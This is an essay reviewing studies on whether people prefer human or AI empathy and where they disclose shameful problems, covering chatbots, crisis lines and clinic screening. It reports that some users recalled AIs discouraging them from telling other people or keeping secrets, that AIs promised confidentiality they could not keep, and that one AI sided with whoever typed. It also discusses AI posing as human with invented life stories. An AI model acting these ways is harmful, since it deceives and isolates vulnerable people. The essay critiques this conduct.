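Wenger and colleagues let people choose between a human and an AI, and never lied to them about the source of a reply. In the first two studies, participants imagined a misfortune, such as finding that their father had died in his sleep, and then picked from a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". Undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, and ChatGPT-4o wrote the AI replies. The third study used better human writers, including some trained crisis responders, and added happy events. In the fourth, people described six experiences from their own lives, chose a human or an AI to answer each one, and later received replies to up to two of them.

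| Study | Participants | Choices that went to the human | People who mostly chose the human | People who mostly chose the AI | People who split evenly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 152 | 57.1% | 61% | 25% | 14% |
| 2 | 196 | 57.8% | 69% | 16% | 14% |
| 3 | 195 | 62.1% | 72% | 11% | 16% |
| 4 | 148 | 58.4% | 48% | 26% | 26% |

Yet people rated the AI's replies higher in all four studies. On a seven-point scale, its replies scored 0.8 to 0.9 points higher than the research assistants' replies, but only about 0.2 points higher than those of the better writers. The gap was 0.26 for replies about people's own experiences.

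The two results are compatible, though Wenger and colleagues call them a paradox, because people chose a source before reading and rated a text afterwards. Someone can prefer a clumsy letter from her sister to a card from a shop and still think the card is better written. The main ratings also left out some of what people may want from a human. The AI had no reliable lead over good human writers on how authentic the reply felt or how connected people felt to its author.

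The ratings are also limited because people rated only the replies they had chosen. The AI might have scored lower on the occasions when they didn't choose to hear from it. The researchers conclude that people benefit from AI empathy when they experience it, but they measured feelings straight after people read a single message, which is weak evidence of benefit.

It is more surprising that people didn't switch to the AI. In the first two studies they chose twenty times, so they had many chances to notice that they liked its replies better. They may have chosen the AI more often as the session went on, which wouldn't show up in an average. If they didn't, they wanted something from the human source besides a better reply.

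The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* presents the argument that people value human empathy partly because giving it takes time and attention. Wenger and colleagues' results only partly support this. People felt more heard when they thought the writer of a reply had made an effort, and in the second and third studies effort mattered more in a human's reply than in an AI's. But they also thought the AI had made more effort than the human. They may have judged effort by how thorough the text looked, or answered as if the AI were a person.

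The 58% is the share of choices that went to the human, and the same person often chose both, so it doesn't mean that 42 people in 100 want an AI. If everyone in the second study had the same 57.8% chance of choosing the human in each of the twenty choices, independently of their other choices, about 69% would mostly choose the human, 18% would mostly choose the AI and 14% would split evenly. The real figures were 69%, 16% and 14%, so that study gives no sign of a separate group who want AI.

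The fourth study is closer to real life, and some people in it did consistently lean towards the AI. The same calculation predicts that 20% would mostly choose it, and 26% did. Even so, lasting differences between people explained only about 15% of the variation in choices, and most of the variation was from one occasion to another.

A service that sent everyone to a human would go against people's choice about four times in ten, and one that sent everyone to an AI would do so about six times in ten. Sorting clients once by preference would not help much, because the same client might want her doctor one day and a chatbot another, so it would make more sense to ask each time.

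A forced choice also doesn't measure how much people care whether they get a human or an AI. People who insisted on a human 16% of the time and tossed a coin otherwise would choose the human 58% of the time.

Rubin and colleagues gauged the strength of the preference by offering people an immediate reply from an AI or a later one from a human. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that people were willing to wait days or weeks. Nautilus, covering a talk by Anat Perry, who led the research, reports that 40% were willing to wait up to two years, while the other 60% preferred an immediate reply from the chatbot. The researchers almost certainly did not make anyone wait two years, so the longest waits are best treated as stated preferences. It is also easier to wait for a reply about an experience described for a study than for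 help on an evening when one is struggling not to drink.

Participants who waited for a human expected one to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them less lonely. Some waited just so a human would read what they had written, even without a reply. Those who picked the AI mainly wanted speed or were curious, so the 60% did not necessarily expect an AI to understand them better.

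### When the problem is embarrassing

Wenger and colleagues' studies didn't vary how ashamed people were. *Do people want empathy from AI?*, their account for general readers, describes a hypothetical academic who has praised a paper to colleagues, is too embarrassed to tell them a journal rejected it, and confides in ChatGPT instead.

Sussman and Yang tested whether people would rather disclose a problem to a human or an AI in *AI Advisers and the Competence-Judgment Tradeoff in Information Disclosure*. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes three experiments. In one, 965 people imagined a problem such as heavy credit card debt. For some the cause was unavoidable medical bills, and for others it was frivolous spending. Most people wanted to explain the problem to a human, except when the cause was embarrassing.

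The Otago survey of embarrassing topics could not separate embarrassment from seriousness. This design addresses that problem by keeping the debt the same and changing mainly its cause. The result supports the idea that embarrassment itself makes people more inclined to choose a machine. However, the debt was imagined, and a drinking problem carries medical risks that a debt doesn't.

A second experiment, with 744 people, varied how embarrassing the subject was and how skilled the advisers were. People chose the AI if the subject was embarrassing enough, such as being caught overstating one's qualifications, or if the AI seemed competent enough. The gap between expected competence and expected judgement predicted disclosure better than either did alone. This resembles the privacy calculus without the risk of a leak. Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*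 quotes the paper's conclusion that the spread of AI advice will depend partly on "how domains differ in the social costs of disclosure".

In the third experiment, people described an embarrassing financial or technical problem of their own, and were paid more for disclosing more. They tried to justify their behaviour 33% of the time to a human and 15% of the time to an AI. This is impression management in a real disclosure, but the justifications can also help the listener. A patient who excuses her drinking by explaining that it began after her divorce gives her doctor useful information.

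Vereckey also writes that an AI option can prompt embarrassed people to seek help. This would matter more than a shift from one adviser to another, because these people would otherwise get no advice. But experiments that offer only a choice between a human and an AI can't measure this effect, because everyone in them has already agreed to ask somebody. A test would offer one group a human or nobody, and another group a human, an AI or nobody. If, hypothetically, 60% of the first group and 45% of the second asked nobody, the AI would have brought in 15 people in every 100. The researchers would also need to count how many people the AI drew away from the human.

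### What concealment gains, and why it can't be had honestly

If people respond better to an AI they take for a human, a company has a motive to hide that its listener is an AI. Kleinert and colleagues show how large the gain can be and where it comes from. In their study, 492 students spent about 15 minutes exchanging typed answers with what seemed to be an unseen partner, on questions designed to bring strangers closer. The researchers had prepared all the partner's answers in advance. Some came from real students and others from PaLM 2, an older Google model that the researchers had told to invent six students.

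When the questions were personal, such as one about a most treasured memory, and both kinds of partner passed for human, people felt closer to the invented students than to the real ones (4.48 against 3.85 on a nine-point scale). Small talk produced no significant difference. Labelling a partner as AI lowered closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, averaged over both kinds of partner, and people wrote less. They still felt about a point closer to a partner labelled as AI at the end than near the start.

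The paper's title overstates the data in saying that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The test of whether the label changed the AI's lead was not significant (p = 0.155). The study shows that an AI label makes people feel less close, but not whether it eliminates the AI's lead.

The lead seems to have come from self-disclosure. PaLM 2's answers contained more words about the self, feelings and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who revealed more. But PaLM 2 described the memories and friendships of students who did not exist. The closeness therefore depended on a false label and an invented life story, and an AI that was honest about itself would have no such story to share.

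The same holds for the label effect in general, which measures what people gain from *believing* that a human wrote to them. Developers can make an AI quicker, more patient or better at understanding without deceiving anyone, but they can provide this gain only by letting people falsely believe that a human wrote the message.

Comfort can be real even if it rests on a false belief that a human is listening. That is some defense of concealing the AI in an experiment that involves a single message and ends with an explanation. It is a much weaker defense for a sensitive disclosure, because people act on what they believe about the listener. If a woman thinks a nurse has read about her drinking, she may expect the nurse to notice when she stops writing, and may see no need to tell anyone else. Concealment would also deny people who would wait just to have a human read their words what they asked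 for.

Concealing AI's role also harms people who never use the system. People value a human's message less when they suspect AI helped write it, and every discovered deception gives them a reason to doubt the next sincere message. Perry warns that as people come to assume AI wrote every message, the emotional connection may begin to disappear.

Leaving AI advice unlabeled may have the same effect as falsely saying a human wrote it. In the first Tilburg experiment, readers rated the quality of GPT-4's advice 4.13 out of 5 when they thought a human wrote it, 4.08 when it had no label and 3.91 when they thought an AI wrote it. These differences were not significant, and the researchers had chosen texts that sounded human.

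A service can also be tempted to promise people a machine while its staff read the transcripts. According to So, an AI loses its appeal to embarrassed people if they fear that a human will eventually see what they wrote. Such a service would therefore gain their disclosures by the same kind of deceit.

When replies are truthfully labeled, AI does better against humans than the label effect alone suggests, because it keeps its advantage in wording. Participants in Wenger and colleagues' research always knew the source and still rated the AI's replies higher. In the first Tilburg experiment, GPT-4's advice under an AI label scored 3.91 for quality, against 3.64 for human advice under a human label. The AI's advice scored lower for emotional empathy, at 3.23 against 3.46.

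## Surveys and interviews: what people say they want

In the choice experiments, people had to pick between a human and an AI when little depended on their answer. In surveys and interviews, researchers can ask people about their own lives, including whom they told, whom they avoided and why, and what they would want in a crisis. The answers are stated preferences or memories, so they don't show how much anyone revealed. They also vary enormously depending on who is answering.

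### What the general public says

In September 2025 a polling company asked 1,519 US adults how comfortable they would be discussing sensitive personal topics with an AI assistant, compared with "a human you know". Verasight's *People are less comfortable raising sensitive topics with AI* gives the answers:

| Answer | Share of adults |
| --- | --- |
| Much less comfortable with AI | 36.4% |
| Somewhat less comfortable with AI | 11.9% |
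| About the same | 20.9% |
| Somewhat more comfortable with AI | 13.1% |
| Much more comfortable with AI | 5.0% |
| Don't know | 12.7% |

In total, 48% would be less comfortable with an AI and 18% more comfortable. The people who preferred a human felt more strongly. Three-quarters of them chose "much less comfortable", while about a quarter of those who leaned towards AI chose "much more comfortable".

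The wording probably made people more likely to choose the human. "A human you know" lets each person think of whoever they would be happiest to tell, and it leaves out doctors and therapists unless the person knows one. "Sensitive personal topics" also lets people choose which topic to think of. A woman who drinks a bottle of wine most evenings might think of her divorce and say she would much rather talk to her oldest friend. She might still ask a chatbot about the wine.

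*I Don't Trust AI* (Bates, Antor and colleagues, 2026) cites a nationally weighted US survey of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21, in which 13.1% had asked generative AI for mental health advice, rising to 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21. About two-thirds of these users asked at least monthly, and 92.7% found the advice somewhat or very helpful. That last figure comes from only about 140 people, all of whom had chosen to ask an AI, so it doesn't show how young people in general would rate such advice.

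Bates and colleagues' own study was much smaller. Fourteen students aged 18 to 23 at a university in the American Midwest, who had all received counselling within the past five years, wrote answers to open questions about AI in counselling. They would mostly accept it for scheduling and similar office work. Some were more cautious about using it to take notes, and in a crisis they preferred human judgement. Fourteen volunteers from one university don't represent students in general, but their answers show that people who grew up with this technology don't necessarily want it in counselling.

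The question was also about AI used within a service where a human was already listening. A student who objects to software taking notes during a session might still type to ChatGPT between sessions.

### Why people tell an AI instead of a person

Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed US adults who had already confided in an AI. They based the survey on reasons they found in 230 Reddit posts about AI and mental distress, and recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All respondents had had a serious mental health concern in the past year, such as self-harm, a hospital stay or symptoms of a diagnosed condition. About half (51.5%) reported suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of being dead or of killing oneself, with or without intent to act.

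The 202 participants could tick as many reasons for using AI as they liked. These were among the options:

| Reason for using AI | Share who ticked it |
| --- | --- |
| Did not want to burden or worry another person | 62.4% |
| Worried about judgement or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Had no one they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Could not afford professional support | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional support soon enough | 29.2% |
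| Did not think the concern was serious enough for a professional | 27.7% |
| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

Fear of burdening others was also the most common choice when participants named their single most important reason, although only 17.8% picked it. Some participants' fear can't have come from having nobody to tell, since 62.4% ticked burden and only 40.1% ticked having no one they trusted, which leaves at least 22% who ticked only the first of these. One participant, who was in therapy, used AI to calm down from panic attacks because they didn't want to burden others. Another expected to have to repay people's emotional support by being useful to them.

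Most participants (71.3%) were already seeing a therapist or taking psychiatric medication, and only 15.3% had gone the whole past year without professional help. Varadarajan and colleagues conclude that AI may fill a "disclosure gap" as well as a gap in access to care. On this view, people have someone to tell but find it too hard to tell them. This is plausible, though people in care vary in how often they can talk to a professional. Only 49.0% were in therapy, so some of the others took medication but had no regular appointment at which to talk, and even those in weekly therapy go most of the week without a session.

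The survey's design also exaggerates the lead of social reasons over practical ones. When Varadarajan and colleagues grouped people's most important reasons, 49.0% fell under relationships, 18.8% under cost and availability, and 5.9% under distrust or fear of the care system. But the list contained four reasons about relationships and only two in each of the other groups. That averages about 12% per reason for relationships and 9% for cost and availability. One of the four relationship reasons, that no trusted person was available in that moment, is arguably a problem of access too. Fear of burdening others still ranks first among individual reasons.

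Some people who feared what a professional might do had a specific consequence in mind. One participant feared being admitted to hospital because nobody else could care for their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease. The drinker similarly feared losing custody. A chatbot appeals to people in this position partly because it can't admit anyone to hospital, so offering them a more sympathetic professional would not remove the obstacle.

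About 33 participants (16.3%) agreed that AI was their only source of mental health support. Seventy per cent of them reported suicidal ideation in the past year, compared with 48% of the rest. The survey can't show whether AI had replaced other support or whether they had none to begin with.

### What people in a crisis remember

People give different reasons when they answer in their own words. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had turned to an AI during a mental health crisis. The researchers recruited them through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a charity. Each person described one memorable occasion, and the researchers coded the accounts for reasons. About 33% mentioned fear of judgement, 32% said no professional or peer was available at the time, and 26% mentioned fear of burdening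 someone.

Fear of burdening is therefore less than half as common here as in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, and it comes third instead of first. The order means little, because with 53 people the gap between 26% and 33% is about four people. The figures are probably lower because of the method. People who see "I did not want to burden or worry another person" on a list may recognise a feeling they wouldn't have thought to write down. A list can also suggest a more respectable reason than the real one, since sparing other people sounds better than being afraid of them. Ajmani and colleagues also asked about one occasion, while the larger survey let people tick anything that had applied over a year.

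The accounts contain a reason that was not on the list. In 40% of them, the crisis began with trouble in a relationship, often with the person the writer would normally have told. One participant's only support was a boyfriend, who was the problem. Another had not come out as LGBTQ and lived among people who were hostile to LGBTQ people. The drinker may be in the same position if she once told everything to the former husband she now fears.

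Crisis helplines don't have this drawback, since a stranger answers, but they were unpopular. More than half of the participants (52.8%) had never tried one, and only three said they would often or always be likely to use one. By contrast, 79% were satisfied with their conversation with the AI. One participant found ChatGPT easier because it took the least effort.

Many participants used the AI to vent (44%), and others asked it for advice (19%), including on what to say to someone else. One used ChatGPT to decide whether to end a friendship, and then to help write the message. A person may therefore tell an AI first and then a human, and a survey question about which one they prefer will not capture this.

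Ajmani and colleagues also interviewed 16 experts, six of them practising clinicians and most of the rest advocates for particular communities. The experts understood why people turn to AI but thought human contact was essential in a crisis. One, who runs a support group for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, said of human connection, "The fact that it's harder than turning to ChatGPT makes it more worthwhile." An expert and a person in distress could therefore agree that talking to a human is harder but draw opposite conclusions. The 53 accounts can't show whether the harder option helps people more.

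### Shame among people who have had therapy

Ash is a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for emotional support. Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier*, tested whether Ash's users valued it more if shame had made therapy difficult for them. Two of the four authors work for Slingshot AI, which also helped fund a third author's research.

The researchers emailed Ash users a survey, which 1,261 people completed. They analysed the 395 who had written comments about therapy, and coded each comment for mentions of shame or stigma, difficulty getting an appointment, and cost. Users who mentioned shame rated Ash's ability to help them 0.45 points higher on a five-point scale. Mentioning cost made no significant difference, perhaps because Ash was free.

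The effect of shame appeared only among people who had already spoken to a mental health professional:

| | Did not mention shame | Mentioned shame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had never seen a professional | 3.96 (73 people) | 3.96 (25 people) |
| Had seen a professional | 3.82 (228 people) | 4.46 (46 people) |

Stamatis and colleagues suggest that shame can outlast the decision to start therapy. A patient may see a therapist every week and still hold back, and an AI offers her something that therapy hasn't. This is consistent with Levy and colleagues' finding that most patients have withheld something from a clinician. One of the Ash users had quit therapy after a single visit because she saw her former brother-in-law on the way out.

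A simpler explanation, however, is that the two groups answered different questions. The survey asked people who had never seen a professional why they hadn't, which prompts them to name an obstacle. It asked people who had seen one for any other thoughts about the experience. Someone who brings up shame in reply to such a general question may have had an especially bad time in therapy, and would naturally think better of the alternative. The researchers' estimate of the difference between the groups is also imprecise, at 0.56 points with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.07, and it depends heavily on the 25 people in the smallest cell.

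People who mentioned cost had 70% more sessions with Ash, and people who mentioned access had 64% more, but those who mentioned shame had, if anything, slightly fewer. Perhaps they wanted to talk about one particular thing and stopped once they had.

Among Ash users who had been in therapy and compared the two, 67% found Ash more helpful. Forty-two people wrote critical comments. The most common complaint, from 17 people, was the absence of a human being. Twelve said the AI couldn't read a face, a tone of voice or a missed appointment, and eight said it didn't challenge them. One woman, who had used Ash for the same problem as her husband, noticed that it always sided with whoever was typing.

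### What people want when someone mentions suicide

Varadarajan and colleagues also asked what an AI should do if someone tells it that they are thinking about killing themselves and that part of them wants to. Participants ranked six replies from most to least appropriate:

- Show standard crisis resources immediately.
- Acknowledge what the person said, then show the resources.
- Connect the person to a human immediately.
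- Ask a few questions about safety and context, then give more tailored resources.
- Ask what kind of help the person wants, and stay in the conversation while offering options.
- Continue the conversation, and give resources only if the person asks or is clearly in immediate danger.

Acknowledging the person and then showing resources came first overall. To compare groups, the researchers combined each participant's rankings into one score:

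**score = average rank of the three engagement replies − average rank of the three resource-or-handoff replies**

In a handoff, a human takes over the conversation. The paper doesn't specify which replies belong to which set, but the first three in the list above are presumably the resource-or-handoff replies. Rank 1 is the best, so a positive score indicates a preference for resources or a handoff. If someone ranks the first three replies 3, 1 and 5, and the last three 2, 4 and 6, the averages are 3 and 4. Subtracting the first average from the second gives a score of +1. Scores can range from −3 to +3.

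Because the six ranks always add up to 21, the two averages always add up to 7. The average ranks below follow from the published scores:

| Participants | Score | Average rank, resources or handoff | Average rank, engagement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No suicidal ideation in the past year | +1.30 | 2.85 | 4.15 |
| Any suicidal ideation in the past year | +0.54 | 3.23 | 3.77 |
| Two or more markers of risk | +0.07 | 3.47 | 3.54 |

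The people who had been closest to danger were thus the least keen on escalation. Varadarajan and colleagues point out that these are the people for whom a clinician would most want to bring in help. But the highest-risk group's score of +0.07 means it was about neutral on average, not opposed to getting help. A sharply divided group could also produce that score. Across the whole sample, 21.8% ranked an immediate human connection first and 24.8% ranked it last, when random ranking would put about 17% at each end.

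The score also doesn't measure the wish for a human on its own, because it combines a list of phone numbers with a live connection to a person. Someone might resent the list but welcome the connection. A person who has had suicidal thoughts for years has probably seen the crisis number many times. The fall from +1.30 to +0.07 could therefore reflect boredom with standard resources, fear of what a human would do, or both.

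The wording adds uncertainty too, because participants judged what was appropriate for "someone". Those without suicidal ideation were mostly judging for a stranger, and people tend to be more cautious for others than for themselves. Those who had had such thoughts were probably imagining themselves. The ranking isn't evidence of what any of them would accept in a crisis, and it doesn't show which reply keeps people safest.

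The same participants did not object to an AI mentioning professional help. Among those who had received such a suggestion, 80% said an AI should make it and fewer than 2% said it should not. The survey found no link between receiving these suggestions and contacting a professional. Participants disagreed about how soon an AI should escalate and how it should do so.

Participants also rated honesty above warmth when scoring the importance of seven qualities in an AI's support. Honesty about its uncertainty and limits scored highest, at 4.46 out of 5, followed by openness about the limits of privacy, at 4.34. Emotional warmth came last but still scored 3.99. Only 34% of those who had seen an AI act like a human therapist thought it should. Yet 70% of those who had been promised confidentiality by an AI approved of the promise, which a chatbot cannot keep if a company stores the conversation.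 Some of the people who most want honesty about privacy may therefore be reassured by a false promise.

Satisfaction is a poor guide to whether people are well served. Participants with suicidal ideation reported about the same benefits from AI as other participants, but more harm and more reliance on it. Of all participants, 14.4% recalled an AI discouraging them from talking to other people or professionals, or suggesting that they keep something secret. The researchers didn't see these conversations, but if the recollections are accurate, AI may have contributed to some people's preference for confiding in it.

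### What callers and crisis-line volunteers say

People who have used a human crisis line give very different answers. Ma, O'Riordan and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology and Automation*, surveyed two groups for Lifeline, Australia's national crisis line. They interviewed 1,300 members of the public by telephone in late 2019, and 553 people who had contacted Lifeline completed an online survey between December 2019 and June 2020.

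The researchers explained that a real person always answers at Lifeline, and that technology might in future help its counsellors, for example by monitoring callers and measuring their distress. About a fifth of each group would support collecting information about callers this way, and about a third would not. Roughly half of each group said they would be less likely to use Lifeline if it did.

Most of the people who gave a reason said they wanted to speak to a real person. The researchers counted 433 of 595 members of the public and 126 of 200 help-seekers who said this. Many had assumed that AI would replace the counsellor, although they had been told otherwise in the question. One help-seeker asked what the point of Lifeline would be if it became another computer, when they could already talk to Siri. Someone in distress is unlikely to read a service's explanation more carefully than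 these respondents read the question, so a crisis line that adopts AI behind the scenes may lose callers who would still have reached a human.

Some people were reluctant because they objected to the monitoring itself, not because of this misunderstanding. One help-seeker warned that automatic detection of distress could bring police or an ambulance to a vulnerable person who only wanted someone to listen. The same fear led some of Varadarajan and colleagues' participants to choose an AI. People in both surveys feared losing control over what happened next, and an AI can seem to prevent or cause that loss, depending on who receives what they tell it.

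Ma and colleagues found no significant difference between the public and the help-seekers after adjusting for age and other characteristics. Only age mattered, with people over 35 more reluctant. But respondents answered before ChatGPT existed, and they compared AI with bank phone menus and scripted voices. Someone who has since had a long conversation with a language model might answer differently, though they might still want a person.

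Crisis-line volunteers hear what people say when they reach a human. *Crisis-line workers' perspectives on AI in suicide prevention* (Greaves and Colucci, 2025) reports interviews from May 2024 with 13 volunteers and staff of Shout, a UK text line, about what an "artificial volunteer" might gain or lose. The findings are the workers' impressions, as no texters took part.

Texters often apologise to volunteers for making them listen, according to the interviews. People can evidently fear burdening even strangers who have signed up to hear about other people's problems, which makes the fear harder to relieve by providing more listeners. Volunteers thought an AI might relieve it, and might also help survivors of sexual abuse, who sometimes end the conversation because they feel too exposed or don't want to talk to a man.

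But the volunteer's effort, which can make a texter feel like a burden, can also make her feel worth the trouble. A trainer described texters who were moved that somebody was giving up time for them, sometimes at three in the morning. One volunteer worried that a texter who got a bot would wonder why other people got a human, and conclude that she wasn't good enough for one. This would be less of a danger if texters chose the AI themselves than if the service assigned it.

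Fear of intervention was common too. One volunteer guessed that three-quarters of texters leave when asked for their surname and address, though he warned against treating the number as data. Another suggested that some people avoid humans at their lowest point because they expect a human to talk them out of suicide. If so, wanting an AI can sometimes be a sign of danger, which would also help explain the falling scores among high-risk participants. However, this is one volunteer's inference about people who weren't talking to him.

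Almost every volunteer had been asked by a texter, "Are you a robot?" Some texters evidently care whether they are talking to a human or a machine, but a frightened person could be hoping for either.

### Why the groups disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from selection bias, which arises when the way researchers find people affects the answers they get. Varadarajan and colleagues, Ajmani and colleagues, and Stamatis and colleagues all surveyed only people who had used AI for support, which excluded anyone who disliked the idea too much to try it.

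The effect can be large. The example below starts with 1,000 adults who answer in the same proportions as Verasight's respondents, with the figures rounded. The share of each group who have confided in an AI is invented.

| How comfortable with AI, compared with a person | Adults | Share who have confided in AI | People eligible for a survey of users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More comfortable | 180 | 50% | 90 |
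| About the same | 210 | 20% | 42 |
| Less comfortable | 480 | 5% | 24 |
| Don't know | 130 | 10% | 13 |

Of the 169 people eligible for a survey of users, 90 (53%) are more comfortable with AI and 14% are less comfortable. In the whole population, 18% are more comfortable with AI and 48% are less comfortable. Both surveys would be accurate, but a service that used the survey of users to plan for the public would badly underestimate how many people want a human.

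Selection continues after the first conversation, because people who find an AI useless tend to stop using it. They are then less likely to be on a company's mailing list or to call themselves users a year later. Only some users then answer the survey. Stamatis and colleagues' main sample was the 31% who wrote comments, and these people rated Ash a little higher than the rest did (3.95 against 3.80).

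Surveys of the public have the opposite weakness, because they include many people who have never confided in an AI and have to guess what it would be like. In the survey that Bates and colleagues cite, nearly nine in ten young people said they had never used AI for mental health advice. Some of them would presumably change their minds after trying it. Others may have confided in an AI but be unwilling to say so. One of Ajmani and colleagues' participants found it too embarrassing to tell people about using AI for mental health, and for such people, admitting to using a chatbot is itself a sensitive disclosure.

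Similar people recruited in different ways gave different answers, which suggests how much recruitment matters. The students in Bates and colleagues' study had all had counselling, and mostly wanted to keep AI out of it. Most of the Ash users who had been in therapy and compared the two thought Ash was better. The students were recruited through a university's email list, and the Ash users through the chatbot's. Lifeline's help-seekers and Ajmani and colleagues' participants had all looked for help at a bad time, but the first group had contacted a human service and wanted a human, while the second had used an AI and were pleased with it. A crisis alone doesn't seem to make people prefer one or the other, although the two surveys were also more than five years apart, and AI improved in that time.

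Like Beets and colleagues' study, these surveys can't show whether people use AI because they already prefer it or come to prefer it by using it. Wenger and colleagues' participants kept choosing the human even while rating the AI's replies higher, which suggests that a good experience isn't always enough to make people prefer AI. Researchers could find out which comes first by surveying people who have never confided in an AI, then surveying them again a year later, after some of them have.

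The questions also differ. Verasight asked about comfort, Ma and colleagues asked about using a service, and Varadarajan and colleagues asked people their reasons for something they had already done. Someone could truthfully tell Verasight that she would be much less comfortable with an AI, then tell Varadarajan and colleagues that she used one to avoid worrying her friend. Wanting to spare her friend doesn't imply that she likes talking to a machine. If her friend asked her directly about the wine, she might prefer to tell the friend.

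This evidence almost entirely misses people who told nobody. They don't appear in surveys of AI users or contact crisis lines. Verasight's sample must include some of them, but its question doesn't distinguish them from other respondents. The drinker has been in this group for most of the time she has had a problem. A better survey would ask a random sample of adults about the last thing they were ashamed of, whom they considered telling, and whether they told anyone.

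## What happened when clinics and crisis services put software first

Some services ask every patient about things people hide, to reach those who have told nobody. Hospitals and clinics have used computers to ask these questions for more than two decades. Their patients had real secrets, and in many cases a doctor was about to read the answers.

### Partner violence

*Between Me and the Computer* (Rhodes, Lauderdale and colleagues, 2002) cites an estimate that 92% of women physically abused by a live-in partner have never told a health care provider. The researchers put a touch-screen questionnaire in the emergency department of an urban university hospital. They told patients with non-urgent complaints that the treating doctor would see the results, and the patients then filled it in privately. Of 248 patients, 83 (33%) reported emotional or physical abuse by a current partner, and 46 (19%)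 gave answers that indicated risky drinking.

Many patients were therefore willing to disclose on a screen something a doctor would read within the hour. The doctor was probably a stranger, which may have helped. The woman who drinks a bottle of wine most evenings, by contrast, would have to face her own doctor again at the next appointment.

Another 222 patients received usual care. Doctors noted partner violence on one of the 178 charts the researchers could find for this group, compared with 19 of 201 in the computer group. Nobody made the doctors ask about violence, so the difference doesn't show that patients hide it from them. A computer that never skips a question would uncover more violence even if patients trusted it no more than they trusted a doctor.

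Simms, Kanengoni and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of data-collection method on reporting of common mental disorder symptoms*, ran a fairer test by putting the same questions to both groups, a total of 1,240 health workers who came for check-ups in Zimbabwe. On some days people answered on paper, and on others they used a tablet with headphones. A research assistant was present either way. People handed the paper form to the assistant, who added up the scores on the spot. The tablet showed the assistant only whether the person had screened positive for each problem.

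Averaged across days, 41.1% reported some form of partner violence on the tablet and 20.8% on paper. (The abstract gives 40.6% and 22.4%.) The difference was larger among men than among women. The assistant learned in both cases whether someone had reported violence, so the tablet's main advantage may have been that nobody read people's individual answers in front of them. That would fit the older sealed-envelope experiments. But participants may not have known what the tablet would show the assistant, and some may have thought it showed nothing.

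Nearly all the extra reports concerned emotional abuse and less severe physical violence. Reports of severe physical violence and sexual violence did not differ significantly, but so few people reported either that the trial could easily have missed a difference.

*Effect of face-to-face interview versus computer-assisted self-interview on disclosure*, a master's thesis by Fincher (2013), found the opposite. Fincher randomly assigned 368 African American women to a computer or an interviewer at clinics of WIC, a US nutrition programme for low-income mothers and young children. The odds of reporting any partner violence in the past year were twice as high with the interviewer. Since 36% of all participants reported it, the rates would be roughly 44% with the interviewer and 28% with the computer if the groups were equal in size.

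Women also reported far more negotiation to the interviewer, meaning calm attempts to settle a disagreement with a partner. Few people would hide that from a computer, so the interviewer may have held their attention or explained the questions better. If so, the result is weak evidence that the women felt safer confiding in a person.

*Approaches to screening for intimate partner violence in health care settings* (2006) describes a larger trial of about 2,460 women in Ontario. The women liked being questioned by a doctor or nurse least, but the method made no significant difference overall to how much violence they reported. As in the experiments on chatbots, people's preferences did not reliably predict what they revealed. The two short sets of questions used in the trial also missed about half of the women whom a longer questionnaire identified, so a clinic could gain more from improving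 the questions than from changing who asks them.

Hussain, Sprague and colleagues (2015), in *A Comparison of the Types of Screening Tool Administration Methods*, pooled six randomised trials and concluded that computers lead to more disclosure. Their numbers don't establish this. The odds of disclosure in an interview were 0.63 times the odds on a computer, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 1.30. Turned round, the odds on a computer were 1 ÷ 0.63, or 1.59 times the odds in an interview, with an interval from 0.77 to 3.23. Computers could therefore be somewhat worse or much better. (The abstract calls this a 37% increase for computers, but 37% is the decrease for interviews.)

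Some people may prefer to tell a computer and others a person, which averages like these don't show. *Effectiveness of ICT-based intimate partner violence interventions*, a review of technology for partner violence, describes a study in which 250 women were screened by both a computer and a health professional. Eighty-five (34%) disclosed violence to the computer and 67 (27%) to the professional. Sixty told both, which leaves about 25 who told only the computer and 7 who told only the professional. A clinic that replaced its staff's questions with a computer would have gained 25 disclosures and lost 7, while one that used both would have learned of 92.

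### Whether anyone acted on the answers

Telling a computer about a problem helps a patient only if someone acts on it. In Rhodes and colleagues' study, doctors received a one-page summary with a prompt to ask about violence, but noted it for only 19 of the 83 patients who had reported abuse. Some charts were missing, so the true share may be nearer 28%, but most of these patients left with no sign on their chart that a doctor had addressed the abuse. They could at least take home a printout with the number of a local service.

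For *Computer-assisted screening for intimate partner violence and control*, Ahmad, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues (2009) recorded women's appointments at a Toronto family practice. Before seeing the doctor, 144 women answered questions on a computer, and staff attached the report to their charts. Another 149 women had an ordinary appointment. Violence or control came up 1.4 times as often when the doctor had the report. Doctors also identified about twice as many women at risk, though the confidence interval for that result included no effect. Some women worried about privacy, or that the computer would interfere with their interaction with the doctor.

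In Zimbabwe, the tablet did not lead to significantly more counselling: 13.2% of the tablet group and 12.1% of the paper group received it. Counselling depended mainly on symptoms of mental illness, which the tablet did less to reveal, so the small difference is less surprising. For severe physical or sexual violence, staff referred people to a charity by giving them its hotline number and, for confidentiality, left them to make the call. But a person who can type an answer she couldn't say aloud may also find it hard to make a phone call.

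### Sexual histories

At one public clinic for sexually transmitted infections, 609 patients answered questions on a computer and then gave a history to a clinician. Among the women, 20.7% told the computer that they had exchanged sex for money or goods, but 9.8% told the clinician. For amphetamine use, the figures were 4.9% and 0.7%. But more women reported symptoms to the clinician (63.7%) than to the computer (55.4%).

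This fits the suggestion that people turn to a machine when they are embarrassed and to a doctor when they want treatment. Many of the women had presumably come about their symptoms. However, everyone used the computer first, so some patients may have left things out with the clinician because they had already typed them.

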